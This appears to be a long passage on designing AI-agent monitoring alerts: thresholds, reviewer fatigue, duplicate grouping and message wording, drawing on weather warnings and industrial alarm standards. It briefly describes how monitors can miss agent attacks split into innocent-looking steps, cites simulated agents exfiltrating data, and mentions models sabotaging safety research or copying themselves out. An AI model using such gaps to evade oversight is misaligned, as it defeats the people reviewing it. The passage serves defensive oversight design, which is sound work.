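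Brooks and Correia estimate that d′ for US tornado warnings was between 1 and 1.35 in 2008–2011. With a false alarm ratio near 75%, their model predicts that raising the threshold enough to cut the ratio by one point lowers the detection rate by about two points. From 2011 to 2015, detection fell more than this, by 17 points for a 3-point drop in the false alarm ratio, although figures for single years are noisy.

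The model assumes that one in ten of the storms forecasters consider will produce a tornado, a figure Brooks and Correia call arbitrary. In a published comment on the 2004 analysis, Glahn (2005) describes its main conclusions as a possible interpretation of plotted results. Brooks and Correia also knew of no work that estimated how much harm misses and false alarms cause. Without such estimates, designers can use the theory to see what they give up by moving the threshold, but not to find the best place for it.

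The monitor in the example catches 90% of harmful transcripts at a false positive rate of 1%, which corresponds to a d′ of about 3.6 if its scores follow the same bell curves. It separates harmful transcripts from harmless ones far better than the forecasters separate tornadoes from non-tornadoes. But only 0.18% of its flags are correct, compared with about 25% of tornado warnings, because harmful transcripts are so rare.

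Designers can use the same model to check whether a second-stage filter does better than a higher threshold. The filter in the example cuts 10,000 false flags to 500 and keeps 14.4 of the 18 true ones. Raising the monitor's threshold until only 500 false flags remained would keep about 12.5 true ones and require no second stage. So the filter catches about two more harmful transcripts a week. If it kept fewer than about 70% of the true flags, it would do worse than the higher threshold. Real scores won't follow the bell curves exactly, especially at the extremes, but a company with labelled test cases can make this comparison directly.

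Raising the threshold can also delay an alert. Many monitors score a transcript repeatedly as the agent works, and a score that builds up over the session reaches a low threshold before a high one. Pramod and colleagues describe a simulated agent that commits to sending password-stealing emails at message 25 and mails stolen financial data to the attacker at message 68. Most evaluations would count a flag at message 71 as a hit, but it would come too late to stop the attack. Pramod and colleagues credit a monitor only if its first flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack. By this measure, all their monitors, including those with good overall detection, did poorly on attacks that a user had split into innocent-looking requests. For a held prompt, the designer should therefore choose the threshold by how many harmful actions it stops in time.

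### When an alert is worth sending

Reading an alert costs something whether or not it is true. Call that cost c. The benefit depends on the probability p that the alert is true, the probability a that the reviewer then acts correctly, and the loss L that a correct response averts. An alert is worth sending when

p × a × L > c

or, equivalently, when p is greater than c / (a × L).

The earlier break-even figure of 1 in 240, for a ten-minute check and a leak that takes 40 hours to clean up, applies only if reviewers always act correctly on true alerts. If they sometimes don't, an alert needs a higher chance of being true to be worth checking. For example, if they act correctly on only 60% of true alerts, that chance must be at least 1 in 144.

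L is only the part of the loss that the reviewer can still prevent. If a prompt is held for review, L may be the whole leak, but in a queue of finished transcripts, L may be only the copies that nobody has downloaded yet. The right threshold for the same action can therefore differ between the two settings.

p is also less objective than it looks, because people disagree about which actions are harmful. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label the same 125 agent actions. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one 87. These were simulated reviewers, but a company whose own staff differ that much doesn't have a single p to put into the formula.

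With *a* fixed at 60%, the rule would send reviewers about 312 of the 514 alerts on the ranked list. This is a poor choice if the extra alerts make reviewers worse at handling the ones they already had.

### When more alerts lead to fewer responses

To allow for this, let a fall as the number of alerts rises, and write it a(n). The expected number of correct responses is then T(n) × a(n). One more alert adds T′(n) true cases, of which reviewers act on a share a(n). It also lowers the response to all the true cases already on the list, at a cost of T(n) × −a′(n). The extra alert helps only while the gain is larger, which rearranges to

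T′(n) / T(n) > −a′(n) / a(n)

In words, the percentage increase in true cases has to exceed the percentage fall in the chance of a correct response.

Suppose the team can read 50 alerts a week properly but will skim if it gets more. The chance of a correct response starts at 90% and falls by 1.5 percentage points for every ten alerts on the list.

| Alerts sent | True cases among them | Chance of a correct response | Correct responses |
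|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.3 | 82.5% | 6.0 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 75% | 7.5 |
| 139 | 11.2 | 69% | 7.7 |
| 200 | 12.3 | 60% | 7.4 |
| 300 | 13.3 | 45% | 6.0 |
| 514 | 14 | 13% | 1.8 |

When reviewers already get 100 alerts, the next one has a 3.75% chance of being true. If it is true, they have a 75% chance of responding correctly, so sending it adds 0.028 correct responses on average. It also makes them less likely to respond correctly to the ten true alerts they already have, which lowers the total by 0.015, so the alert is still worth sending. At 200 alerts, the next one adds 0.009 and loses 0.018. The best number is about 139 alerts, and a team that gets 300 makes no more correct responses than a team that gets 50.

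Accounting for review time lowers the best number of alerts a little further. Adding alerts is worthwhile only while T′(n)a(n) + T(n)a′(n) exceeds c / L. If a check takes ten minutes (c) and the loss is 40 hours (L), this condition stops holding at about 124 alerts. The 312 alerts from the simple cost rule would lead to 5.8 correct responses, slightly fewer than 50 alerts would.

Both curves are invented, and the answer is sensitive to them. If reviewers read exactly 50 alerts and pick them at random from whatever arrives, sending more than 50 never helps, because each extra alert displaces one that is, on average, more likely to be true. If they work down a ranked list from the top and stop when they run out of time, the extra alerts at the bottom do little harm that week, though they may lead reviewers to expect less from next week's list.

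Roulston and Smith studied a related problem for weather warnings. In their model, people pay for protection only when they act on a warning, whereas a company pays for review even when the alert is false. Suppose protection costs 1% of the loss it prevents. If everyone acts on every warning, forecasters should warn when the chance of the event exceeds 1%. If people become moderately less likely to act as warnings become less certain, the best threshold can be about 30%, and using it can halve the total cost.

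That saving depends on forecasts often being confident. When confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, the best threshold saves less than 5%. An AI company looking for rare sabotage, with reviewers who have lost patience with false alarms, is probably closer to this case. Adjusting the threshold wouldn't help it much, and improving the monitor or making the alerts easier to check would help more.

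### Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer

Turan simulated this trade-off for AI agents, using 125 actions that a coding agent might take. Turan labelled the actions by hand, 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions above the threshold went to a simulated reviewer, and the others ran automatically.

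Turan first assumed that reviewers do not tire. The penalty was 1 for escalating a safe action, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 for letting through one that should have been blocked. With those values, escalating almost everything gave the lowest total penalty.

The reviewer in the fatigue simulation makes no mistakes up to a capacity C. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches a floor of 20%:

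reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − C))

With this reviewer, escalating everything was no longer the best policy.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at the best share | Dangerous actions let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and says so. When everything goes to the reviewer, the risk scores play no part, so the 57% follows entirely from the formula and the order of the actions. The simulation shows that over-escalation can reduce safety if reviewers tire in roughly this way, but it isn't evidence that they do. Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, which is some evidence of fatigue but not enough to establish the curve.

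The 64% share shouldn't guide anyone's settings either. Two-thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous because the set was deliberately filled with hard cases, whereas a real agent's actions are nearly all harmless. The best policy also sent about 80 actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, because the exhausted reviewer still catches one dangerous action in five, while automatic approval catches none. If the exhausted reviewer caught fewer, the best share would probably be lower.

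A little evidence comes from outside the simulation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which targeted escalation caught about 15% more true cases than blanket oversight at a false positive rate of 1%. It warns that the gain may not hold at another threshold, and it treats the size of the review queue as part of the monitor's configuration.

### If a miss would be catastrophic

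A limit on alerts can look reckless to someone worried about a model that sabotages safety research or copies itself outside the company, because a few hundred wasted checks are trivial compared with that harm. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* makes this argument with a story about a shepherd boy who warns of a 5% chance of a wolf. When the villagers complain that no wolf came, he answers that a false alarm does much less harm than a missed wolf.

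Under the cost rule, the probability that justifies an alert falls towards zero as the loss L grows. But in the volume condition, a larger L also raises the value of the true cases that extra alerts would crowd out. In the example, however far the loss rises above 40 hours, the best number of alerts rises from 124 to no more than 139. Beyond that point, each additional alert makes reviewers more likely to miss the catastrophe.

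People may also stop reading alerts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that in 80 of 290 incident reports, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. Some users had switched approval off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

A very large loss justifies hiring more reviewers. At ten minutes each, reading all 514 alerts would take 86 hours a week, or just over two full-time jobs, which would cost far less than almost any catastrophe. Reading all 10,018 of the monitor's flags would take about 42 people and recover up to 3.6 more harmful transcripts a week, which might also be worth it. Reading every transcript would take more than 4,000 people. A company that expects catastrophic harm but pays for only 50 readings would be making a mistake if it lowered the threshold instead of hiring more reviewers.

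Adding reviewers doesn't fully solve the problem, because each reviewer will see very few true cases and people tend to miss rare targets. For the worst actions, it's safer for software to block the action first and ask a person afterwards, because the protection then doesn't depend on how long the review queue is.

### What control rooms allow

Refineries and chemical plants have had numerical limits on alarms for decades. The best known come from *Alarm Systems*, Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), first published in 1999 and now in its fourth edition (2024). *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) gives the original figures. In normal operation, fewer than one alarm per ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, one to two is manageable, and more than ten is very likely to be unacceptable. In the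 ten minutes after a major upset, up to ten alarms should be manageable, and more than 100 will probably make the operator give up on the system.

The American standard, ISA-18.2, has similar numbers. In *How to Solve Common Problems with Industrial Alarm Systems*, Dunn and Sands, two leaders of the committee behind the standard, call six alarms an hour acceptable, 12 about the most an operator can manage, and 30 too many. They add that not everyone agrees.

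Plants often exceed these limits. Of 37 operator consoles that Reising and Montgomery compared, about a third met the target for normal running and none met the target for upsets. Twenty-four had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100 alarms. The companies tended to submit data from their better consoles, so the industry as a whole was probably doing worse. Before the explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in 1994, staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page from the UK safety regulator, HSE.

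Experiments suggest that the limits are cautious. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes two experiments at Louisiana State University. In the first, students on a pipeline simulator responded as quickly at ten alarms per ten minutes as at one, but slowed down at 20. In the second, professional operators worked for an hour at 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. They took 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. A queue began to form at the highest rate, as expected, since 30 alarms at 26 seconds each take 13 minutes to handle. Neither group had the other duties of a real shift, so these rates are an upper bound on what operators could handle at work.

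These numbers don't transfer directly to a review queue, because an operator deals with an alarm in seconds and a reviewer may need ten minutes for a transcript. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, whether an industrial alarm load is acceptable over short periods also depends on the work each alarm requires, not on the number of alarms.

The share of time spent on alarms carries over better. Reising and Montgomery cite an estimate of 49 seconds per alarm, based on videos of operators in simulator training. At one alarm every ten minutes, that is 8% of the operator's time. A security engineer who spent 8% of a 40-hour week on ten-minute checks could handle about 20 alerts a week. A full-time reviewer who stayed below the 80% workload that Reising and Montgomery take as a ceiling could handle about 190.

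A company can use such figures to limit each reviewer's load. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum for each level of risk and each period. If the load exceeds it, the system should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. These steps are better than letting the queue grow, because they make the agents' work wait for review instead of making reviewers rush.

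One experiment tried to separate the number of alarms from the share that are true, which usually change together. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton, Harrison and colleagues had 45 people sort a stream of messages into targets and non-targets. People were less accurate at one message a second than at one every four or eight seconds. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between streams with 2%, 6% and 10% targets. With five people in each combination, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and sorting short messages is much simpler than judging an agent's intent. The result is still some reason to worry more about the 514 alerts than about the precision of 2.8%.

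### Grouping duplicates and handling routine cases automatically

A few sources often produce most of the alerts. OE Digital's *Cause for alarm* cites evidence that a small number of alarm points cause half of all industrial alarms. Some of these are "chattering" alarms, which switch on and off repeatedly as a measurement hovers around its limit. Dunn and Sands recommend adding a delay before the alarm clears. A 60-second delay turns a burst of chatter into a single alarm.

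The equivalent for an AI monitor is to merge alerts that have the same cause. If half of the 514 alerts came from ten recurring causes, such as a test script that contains fake passwords, merging would leave 267 entries. If all the duplicates were false alarms, precision would rise from 2.8% to 5.4%, and a reviewer who read 50 entries in random order would find an average of 2.7 true cases instead of 1.4. Merging has a smaller downside than raising the threshold because it doesn't remove any alerts from the queue.

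Grouping alerts can hide a true case among harmless ones. An agent that copies real passwords might trigger the same rule as the test script. Grouping by rule alone would merge the two, while grouping by rule, agent, file and destination would keep them separate. An entry should also return to the reviewer when the group changes, for example when the agent starts sending the file to a new address. Recording the number of repeats also helps, because an agent that tries a blocked action 40 times is more worrying than one that tries it once.

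Other alerts don't need a person. The UK regulator advises that every alarm should have a defined response. Dunn and Sands report that plants commonly remove half of their alarms when they review them one by one, though they stress that the aim is to have the right alarms, not just fewer. Items that an operator should know about but needn't act on go to a separate list. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that automated policy can handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people review those that are irreversible, high-impact, new or uncertain. For example, if an agent writes a temporary file in the wrong folder, software can move the file and log the move.

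The cost rule helps identify these cases. When p × a × L is below c, a human check costs more than it saves. But the rule applies to one action at a time, and some attacks consist of steps that each look routine. The simulated agent that stole the financial data began by searching for a company's staff website, drafting an email and opening an account. Software that closed each of those steps as harmless and deleted the record would have destroyed the evidence needed to monitor the whole session.

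Reviewers may need that evidence too. Stanton and colleagues describe a study by Sanquist and Fujita in which a new display cut alarms by 80%. The operators took more control actions and needed longer to bring the plant under control, possibly because some of the missing alarms had been helping them follow events. A reviewer who opens an alert about an agent should therefore be able to see the flags that the system grouped or closed for the same session, even though none of them warranted its own alert.

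## Writing the alert message

Suppose a coding agent tries to post an internal report on a public site, and the reviewer's screen shows "Anomalous behaviour, score 0.87". The monitor was right to flag this, but the reviewer can't tell from the alert which agent acted, what it did, or whether the report has left the company, and has to read the transcript to find out. If that takes ten minutes per alert, a team with 50 alerts a week spends more than eight hours on it, mostly recovering information that the monitor already had.

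Mileti and Sorensen say that a public warning should contain its source, the hazard, the location, the time, and guidance on what to do. They also say its style should be specific, consistent, certain, clear and accurate. For example, this 30-word warning has all five kinds of content: "The National Weather Service has detected a tornado at the airport. It will reach the east side of town by 5:15. If you live there, go to your basement now."

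Most of the style advice applies easily to a monitor's alerts. Being specific means naming the file instead of writing "sensitive data". Being consistent means not calling a matter urgent in the headline when the text below gives the reviewer until Monday. Certainty is harder, because wording every alert confidently would mislead reviewers when five in six are false. But the company can state with certainty what the log contains ("the agent ran this command at 14:03") and what the reviewer should do first, and hedge only the interpretation.

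### The hazard and the instruction

Research on wireless emergency alerts, the short warnings that US authorities send to mobile phones, has tested these contents in the most detail. The alerts originally had a limit of 90 characters. *Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices* (Bean, Liu and colleagues, 2014) reports eight experiments, run for the Department of Homeland Security, on what the alerts should contain.

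In one experiment, 468 people read a long message about a radiological emergency. Some read the complete message, and others read a version missing one of its five parts. Without the guidance, the share of people who scored in roughly the upper half of all participants on understanding what to do fell from 52% to 17%, and more people intended to look for further information before acting. Without the description of the hazard, the share who scored that high on understanding the risk fell from 55% to 33%. Leaving out the source, location or time did no clear harm.

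The alert "Anomalous behaviour, score 0.87" leaves out the two kinds of information that mattered most, which are what the agent did and what the reviewer should do about it.

The other three kinds of content probably matter more in a real emergency than in an imagined one. Bean and colleagues also surveyed residents of Boulder, Colorado, after a severe flood in 2013. More than a quarter of the people who received an alert about "this area" did not think it was meant for them. People who had received more information about when to expect the flood began avoiding flooded areas sooner, and no other content was significantly linked to how soon people did so.

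A map helped people see the danger as their own only if it marked their location. Of the people given such a map, 64% scored high on perceived personal risk, compared with 48% of those given no map and 43% of those given a map without their location. The equivalent for a reviewer is a line that connects the incident to something they know, such as "this is the customer database that your team runs".

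Familiar wording can also be less clear than the writer thinks. Among Boulder residents who received an alert, 28% didn't know or wrongly guessed what "NWS" stood for. People who heard the siren message to move to "higher ground" had widely varying ideas of how high that was. "Investigate" is just as vague, since a reviewer could reasonably take it to mean anything from reading one command to interviewing the user. Making the message more frightening doesn't seem to help, since residents' fear was unrelated to how soon they acted.

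The best order for the parts of a message depends on its length. In 90-character messages, putting the source and guidance first did slightly better than the official order, though the difference was weak. In long messages, putting them first confused people, who had to read many instructions before learning what had happened. For long messages, the researchers recommend giving the source, hazard, guidance, location and time, in that order. An alert that includes evidence from a transcript will usually be long.

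### From 90 characters to 360

Bean and colleagues tested the effect of alert length on 155 people in a laboratory. One group read a standard 90-character alert about a radiological emergency. The others read improved versions of 90, 140 or 1,380 characters. The percentages are again the share of people who scored in the upper part of each scale.

| Message | Understanding and belief | Sense of personal risk | Intention to seek more information first |
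|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 90 characters | 33% | 38% | 54% |
| Improved, 90 characters | 44% | 59% | 52% |
| Improved, 140 characters | 43% | 37% | 54% |
| Improved, 1,380 characters | 80% | 66% | 29% |

The longest message did significantly better than the standard one on all three outcomes. With about 39 people per message, most of the differences among the shorter messages could be due to chance. The experiment measured what people said they would do after reading about an imaginary emergency, and people in a laboratory probably read more patiently than people on a busy street.

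The extra information, rather than the length itself, probably helped. In other experiments, the researchers compared messages about radiation, a shooter and a tsunami. At 90 characters, 28% of people scored well on interpreting the radiation message, compared with 51% for the tsunami. At 1,380 characters, people's understanding no longer differed significantly between the three hazards. The researchers suggest that people fill the gaps in a short message with what they already believe about the hazard.

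Reviewers may fill gaps in an alert with what they have seen before. If an alert contains only "credential access", a reviewer who has closed twenty false alarms about test passwords will probably imagine another test password. The alert needs enough detail to distinguish the new case from those false alarms.

US authorities can now send alerts of 360 characters, a length that Bean and colleagues did not test. *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Olson, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) found that only 8.5% of the alerts it studied contained all five contents, though the 360-character alerts did so more often than the 90-character ones.

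### Why people check first

People who receive a warning often look for more information before they act, which researchers call milling. After the false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018, most surveyed residents spent time looking for information instead of seeking shelter at once, according to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*. Training doesn't remove the habit. A participant in Bean and colleagues' focus group said that "even as an emergency manager, I don't think I would take shelter first".

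Wood, Mileti and colleagues (2017) found in *Milling and Public Warnings* that longer warnings made people less inclined to seek and confirm information, so they responded sooner. The paper has the same six authors as the report for the Department of Homeland Security, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

Links may help too. In the Boulder survey, people who received a message containing a link began avoiding flooded areas an average of about 112 minutes after the first alert, compared with 298 minutes for people who didn't. The link may not have caused the difference, since people with better sources of information may have received more links. Those who followed a link reported spending an average of 48 minutes on the linked pages. A link to the top of a long transcript could similarly waste a reviewer's time, so links in alerts should open at the relevant line.

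A household in the path of a tornado loses time by checking the warning, but checking is most of a reviewer's job. Designers should therefore try to make checking quick without discouraging it. The students in the simulated chemical plant could check alarms quickly and conclusively, and they checked most of them.

Faster checks also let a team handle more alerts. In the earlier example of a ranked list, the first 50 alerts contained 7.3 true cases and the first 100 contained 10. If a better message halves the time per alert, the same reviewers can read 100 alerts instead of 50 and would see almost three more harmful transcripts a week.

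### The Warning Lexicon

Alert writers often have little time, and if they have to compose each message from scratch, as few as 8.5% of messages may be complete. *The Warning Lexicon* (Sutton, Olson and Waugh, 2023) provides prompts and a template for each type of hazard. It covers 48 hazards with their likely impacts and includes 112 statements of protective action. Jeannette Sutton's 2025 slides, published by the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), divide the writing into steps. The writer describes the location using boundaries or landmarks, gives the time at which the hazard or the action begins, states what people should do, and adds where they can learn more.

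*The Complete Message is the Best Message* (Sutton, Olson and colleagues, 2025) compared Lexicon messages with complete and incomplete ordinary messages about blackouts, police incidents, infectious diseases, heavy snow and chemical releases. Among 973 participants from New York City, those who read a Lexicon message understood it better, believed it more, and felt more able to act than those who read an ordinary message, even one with all five contents. The study was conducted by the Lexicon's developers and measured what people thought, not what they did in an emergency.

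Olson, Walpole and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Hazard Naming in Wireless Emergency Alerts*, found that people also understood a message better when it named the hazard and described the signs by which they could recognise it. For wildfires, this information made people more confident that they could act when the recommended actions seemed difficult.

AI companies could write a similar lexicon, because many flags fall into familiar types, such as leaked data, deleted files, bypassed permissions and tampered tests. For each type, staff who know the systems could describe the likely harm and a first action in advance. The monitor would then fill in only the details of the case, so less of the alert would depend on a language model's wording. Software can also block any alert with an empty field unless the monitor marks that field "not known".

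Templates can also make a serious alert look like the many before it, which encourages habituation. The fixed wording should therefore take up as little of the first line as possible. The company also needs a general template for incidents that fit no existing type, or the monitor will put new kinds of misbehaviour into old categories.

*The Post-Alert Lexicon* (Sutton, Walpole and colleagues, 2025) provides templates for follow-up messages that tell people a hazard is over and what they can resume doing. The templates are meant to reduce the uncertainty that the first alert created. A reviewer who stopped an agent could receive a similar message about what the investigation found and whether the agent is running again.

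### Browser warnings that people obeyed without understanding

Computer-security researchers have tried to apply much of the same advice to software warnings. In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues redesigned the page that Google's Chrome browser shows when an attacker might be able to read a user's connection to a website. They replaced a long technical paragraph with one plain sentence about what attackers might steal, made the safe choice a bright blue button, and hid the option to continue behind a link marked "Advanced".

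In a field experiment, users turned back after 58.3% of warnings with the redesign, compared with 30.9% with the old design. When the new text appeared in the old layout, they turned back after only 32.1%, so almost all of the improvement came from the layout. After Google released the redesign to everyone, the rate rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% several months later.

People still understood the warning poorly with the new text. Felt and colleagues asked people what might happen if they ignored the warning and offered two answers, that a hacker might read their email or that their computer might get malware. With the new text, 49% chose correctly, up from 38% with the old text but no better than guessing. With either text, only 18% correctly chose bank statements when asked what a hacker could see if they ignored the warning on a bank's website. Most people thought everything on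 the list was at risk, including documents on their own computer.

The researchers' main goal was to make people understand, and they considered safe behaviour second best. They think they failed at the main goal partly because the advice on wording conflicts. It is hard to keep a warning short and free of technical terms while also making it specific and complete, and they chose to keep it short.

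Obeying a warning without understanding it is often good enough for a browser user, who usually loses little by turning back, but it is a poor basis for a reviewer's decision. Felt and colleagues couldn't tell which warnings concerned real attacks, so they don't know whether the extra obedience was mostly justified. If a company puts a large "Stop the agent" button under every alert, reviewers will probably stop more agents, including many that were doing nothing wrong. The company would record a higher response rate even if its reviewers were no better at telling which alerts were true.

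Layout is still useful where one choice is clearly safer. At a held prompt, refusing loses a few minutes and approving may publish the report, so the prompt should make refusal easier. In a review queue, no single answer is safe, so the alert has to help the reviewer judge. A prominent "Dismiss" button could lead reviewers to miss true cases, and a prominent "Escalate" button could overload the next team.

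### What reviewers of AI agents need to see

Very few experiments have tested what information helps people review AI agents, and the recent ones tested approval prompts or finished work instead of a monitor's alerts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an alert. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send the auditor that file. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the file came from.

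Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each person saw one of four interfaces.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
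| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging the same facts around the consequence may have helped further. The adjusted improvement was 7.9 percentage points, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 4-point worsening to a 20-point improvement. People decided about five seconds faster with the arranged version than with the log.

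The arranged version placed the user's original words at the top. Just above the buttons was a statement that the file came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor, without calling this a violation. The reviewer had to compare the statement with the user's instruction, and could open the log entries behind it. This is a good model for an alert that someone has to judge, because it saves reviewers from piecing the events together but leaves the decision to them. It didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with either the log or the arranged version.

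Fuller information also made people refuse more legitimate requests, and whether that matters depends on how common harm is among the actions reviewed. In the earlier example, 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful and 8 of the monitor's 48 alerts are true. If reviewers behaved as in this study, replacing the short description with the arranged version on those 48 alerts would stop about 2.5 more harmful actions and block 2.3 more harmless ones. Doing the same for all 10,000 actions would stop about three more harmful ones and block nearly 600 more harmless ones. Real reviewers would adjust to how rare harm is, so 600 is probably too high, but it makes sense to save the full message for actions that a monitor has already flagged.

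Better organised evidence can also make people more confident when they are wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check a web-browsing agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the last study, a new interface listed the task's requirements with check marks, set out the agent's assumptions, and linked both to the relevant steps. With it, people who correctly found an error took 230 seconds on average instead of 271. Accuracy barely changed, from 73% to 77%, but when people accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

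An earlier study in the same paper suggests one reason. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Participants noticed wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the gap isn't reliable. These results are still a reason to build an alert around what the agent changed, since a step-by-step account can sound sensible even when the outcome is bad.

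People also need help choosing what to check. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. Many missed the defects but were highly confident, because they ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed them. Some found evidence of a defect but misread it.

Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) wanted to know whether an action matched their request, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. Public warnings have no equivalent of the first question, because no one requests the hazard. An alert about an agent should include the user's request, since the same command can be a leak in one session and the assigned task in another.

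### Rewriting "anomalous behaviour, score 0.87"

The alert below is about the agent that tried to publish an internal report after its first upload failed. The names and details are invented. The left column shows which part of a public warning each field matches.

| Public warning | Field | Text of the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Sent by | Data-leak monitor, using the agent's commands and their results |
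| Hazard | What the agent did | Tried to post an internal outage report on a public website. The system is holding the upload. |
| Guidance | First action | Keep the hold. Open the report and look for customer names or passwords. |
| Location | Model and task | Coding agent, session 4471, working for Priya Nair. Her request: "Write up last week's outages and save the report to the team drive." |
| Hazard | Evidence | Line 212: upload to team drive, permission denied. Line 215: create public page from outage-report. |
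| Time | When | 14:03 today. The agent will wait until you answer. |
| Hazard | At stake if true | Anyone could read and copy the report. Deleting the page would not recall the copies. |
| No equivalent | Likeliest innocent explanation | The company may have cleared this report for publication. If so, the first page has a "Public" label. |

The line names the "data-leak monitor" instead of giving an anonymous score. A reviewer who knows how often that monitor has been right can take its record into account, and "data-leak" is easier to recognise than an internal abbreviation. The line also gives the basis for the monitor's finding.

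The description of the action replaces "anomalous behaviour", which means only that the agent did something unusual. Many unusual actions are harmless, and a reviewer can't tell from the phrase what the danger is. The reviewer learns from the second sentence whether the report has already left the company, which is the most urgent question. If it had, the first step would be to take the page down.

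The first action is a check with a clear result. If the instruction were just "Investigate", the reviewer would have to choose a check, and the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* often chose badly. The action comes directly after the description of what happened, as Bean and colleagues recommend for long messages.

The alert quotes Priya Nair's request so that the reviewer can see that she asked the agent to share the report on the team drive and it tried a public site instead. A paraphrase such as "asked the agent to share a report" would have hidden that difference.

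The evidence needs both lines because line 215 alone might be an ordinary command to publish a page, and line 212 shows that the agent turned to the public site after the drive rejected the file. The monitor should supply only the line numbers, and software should copy the lines from the log, so that the monitor can't misquote them. Each number should link to that point in the full transcript.

The time field gives when the action happened and, separately, how long the reviewer has to act. The original wireless alerts gave only the time the message expired, which Bean and colleagues found confusing and possibly dangerous, since people need to know when to start acting.

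The statement of the stakes describes the ordinary result of the action and whether anyone could reverse it. It leaves out the worst imaginable case, such as a competitor finding the report and the company losing its biggest customer. If every alert described a disaster, the reviewer could not tell which ones were serious.

The innocent explanation is the part of the alert that differs most from public warnings. A flood warning that gave reasons to stay at home would be dangerous, but a reviewer will look for an innocent explanation anyway, and most alerts have one. The explanation has to show why no harm would follow, so an innocent motive isn't enough. For example, "The agent was only looking for another place to save the file" is probably true, but the report would still be public. The field should therefore give a fact that would make the action acceptable and a quick way to check it.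 None of the experiments described here tested this field. It could give a busy reviewer an excuse to dismiss the alert, so a company should test alerts with and without it.

The score has gone from the message, because a reviewer could easily read 0.87 as an 87% chance that the agent did something harmful.

### Long alerts that nobody reads

The rewritten alert has about 130 words and takes roughly half a minute to read. That is a small part of a ten-minute review, but people often spend much less time on a warning. Felt and colleagues report that Chrome users decide within 2.1 seconds on half of the warnings they see, which is enough time to read about eight words at four words a second.

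Emergency managers in Bean and colleagues' focus group also thought the public wouldn't read more than 140 characters. They preferred messages of that length, even though they accepted that only the 1,380-character message contained enough information for people to protect themselves. Hossain and colleagues' participants also rated the two fullest interfaces as much more demanding than the short prompt.

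Designers can make the first few words of an alert useful to someone who reads nothing else, as in "Agent tried to post internal report publicly." The first action to take comes next, followed by the details for anyone who wants to check. The evidence should stay on the same screen, because people often don't open it otherwise. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, some participants didn't view all the screenshots when several supported one claim. Two or three decisive lines will probably get more attention than twenty.

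### Summaries that mislead

An incorrect alert is more dangerous when it is clear and complete than when it is vague, because the reviewer has less reason to open the transcript. Hossain and colleagues gave their participants correct statements of the consequences, so their study doesn't show what happens when a monitor describes events incorrectly.

Monitors sometimes raise false alarms. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives an example in which researchers planted a hint at the answer to a question. The model being watched ignored the hint and reasoned to the correct answer. The monitor, a small older model, still flagged it for misbehaviour and wrote a fluent rationale about the model's step-by-step justification. A reviewer who read only that rationale could not have known that the model had done the right thing.

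Finding the right evidence is also hard for monitors. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight AI models could identify decisions by coding agents that a user ought to check, and point to the evidence for them. Organising the agent's record into linked groups of actions improved most results, but even with this help, no model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures on real coding sessions. An alert may therefore quote real lines from the record that are irrelevant, or leave out the line that would show the agent did nothing wrong. Alerts should always link to the full session and list what the monitor couldn't find, for example "no record of who can open this page".

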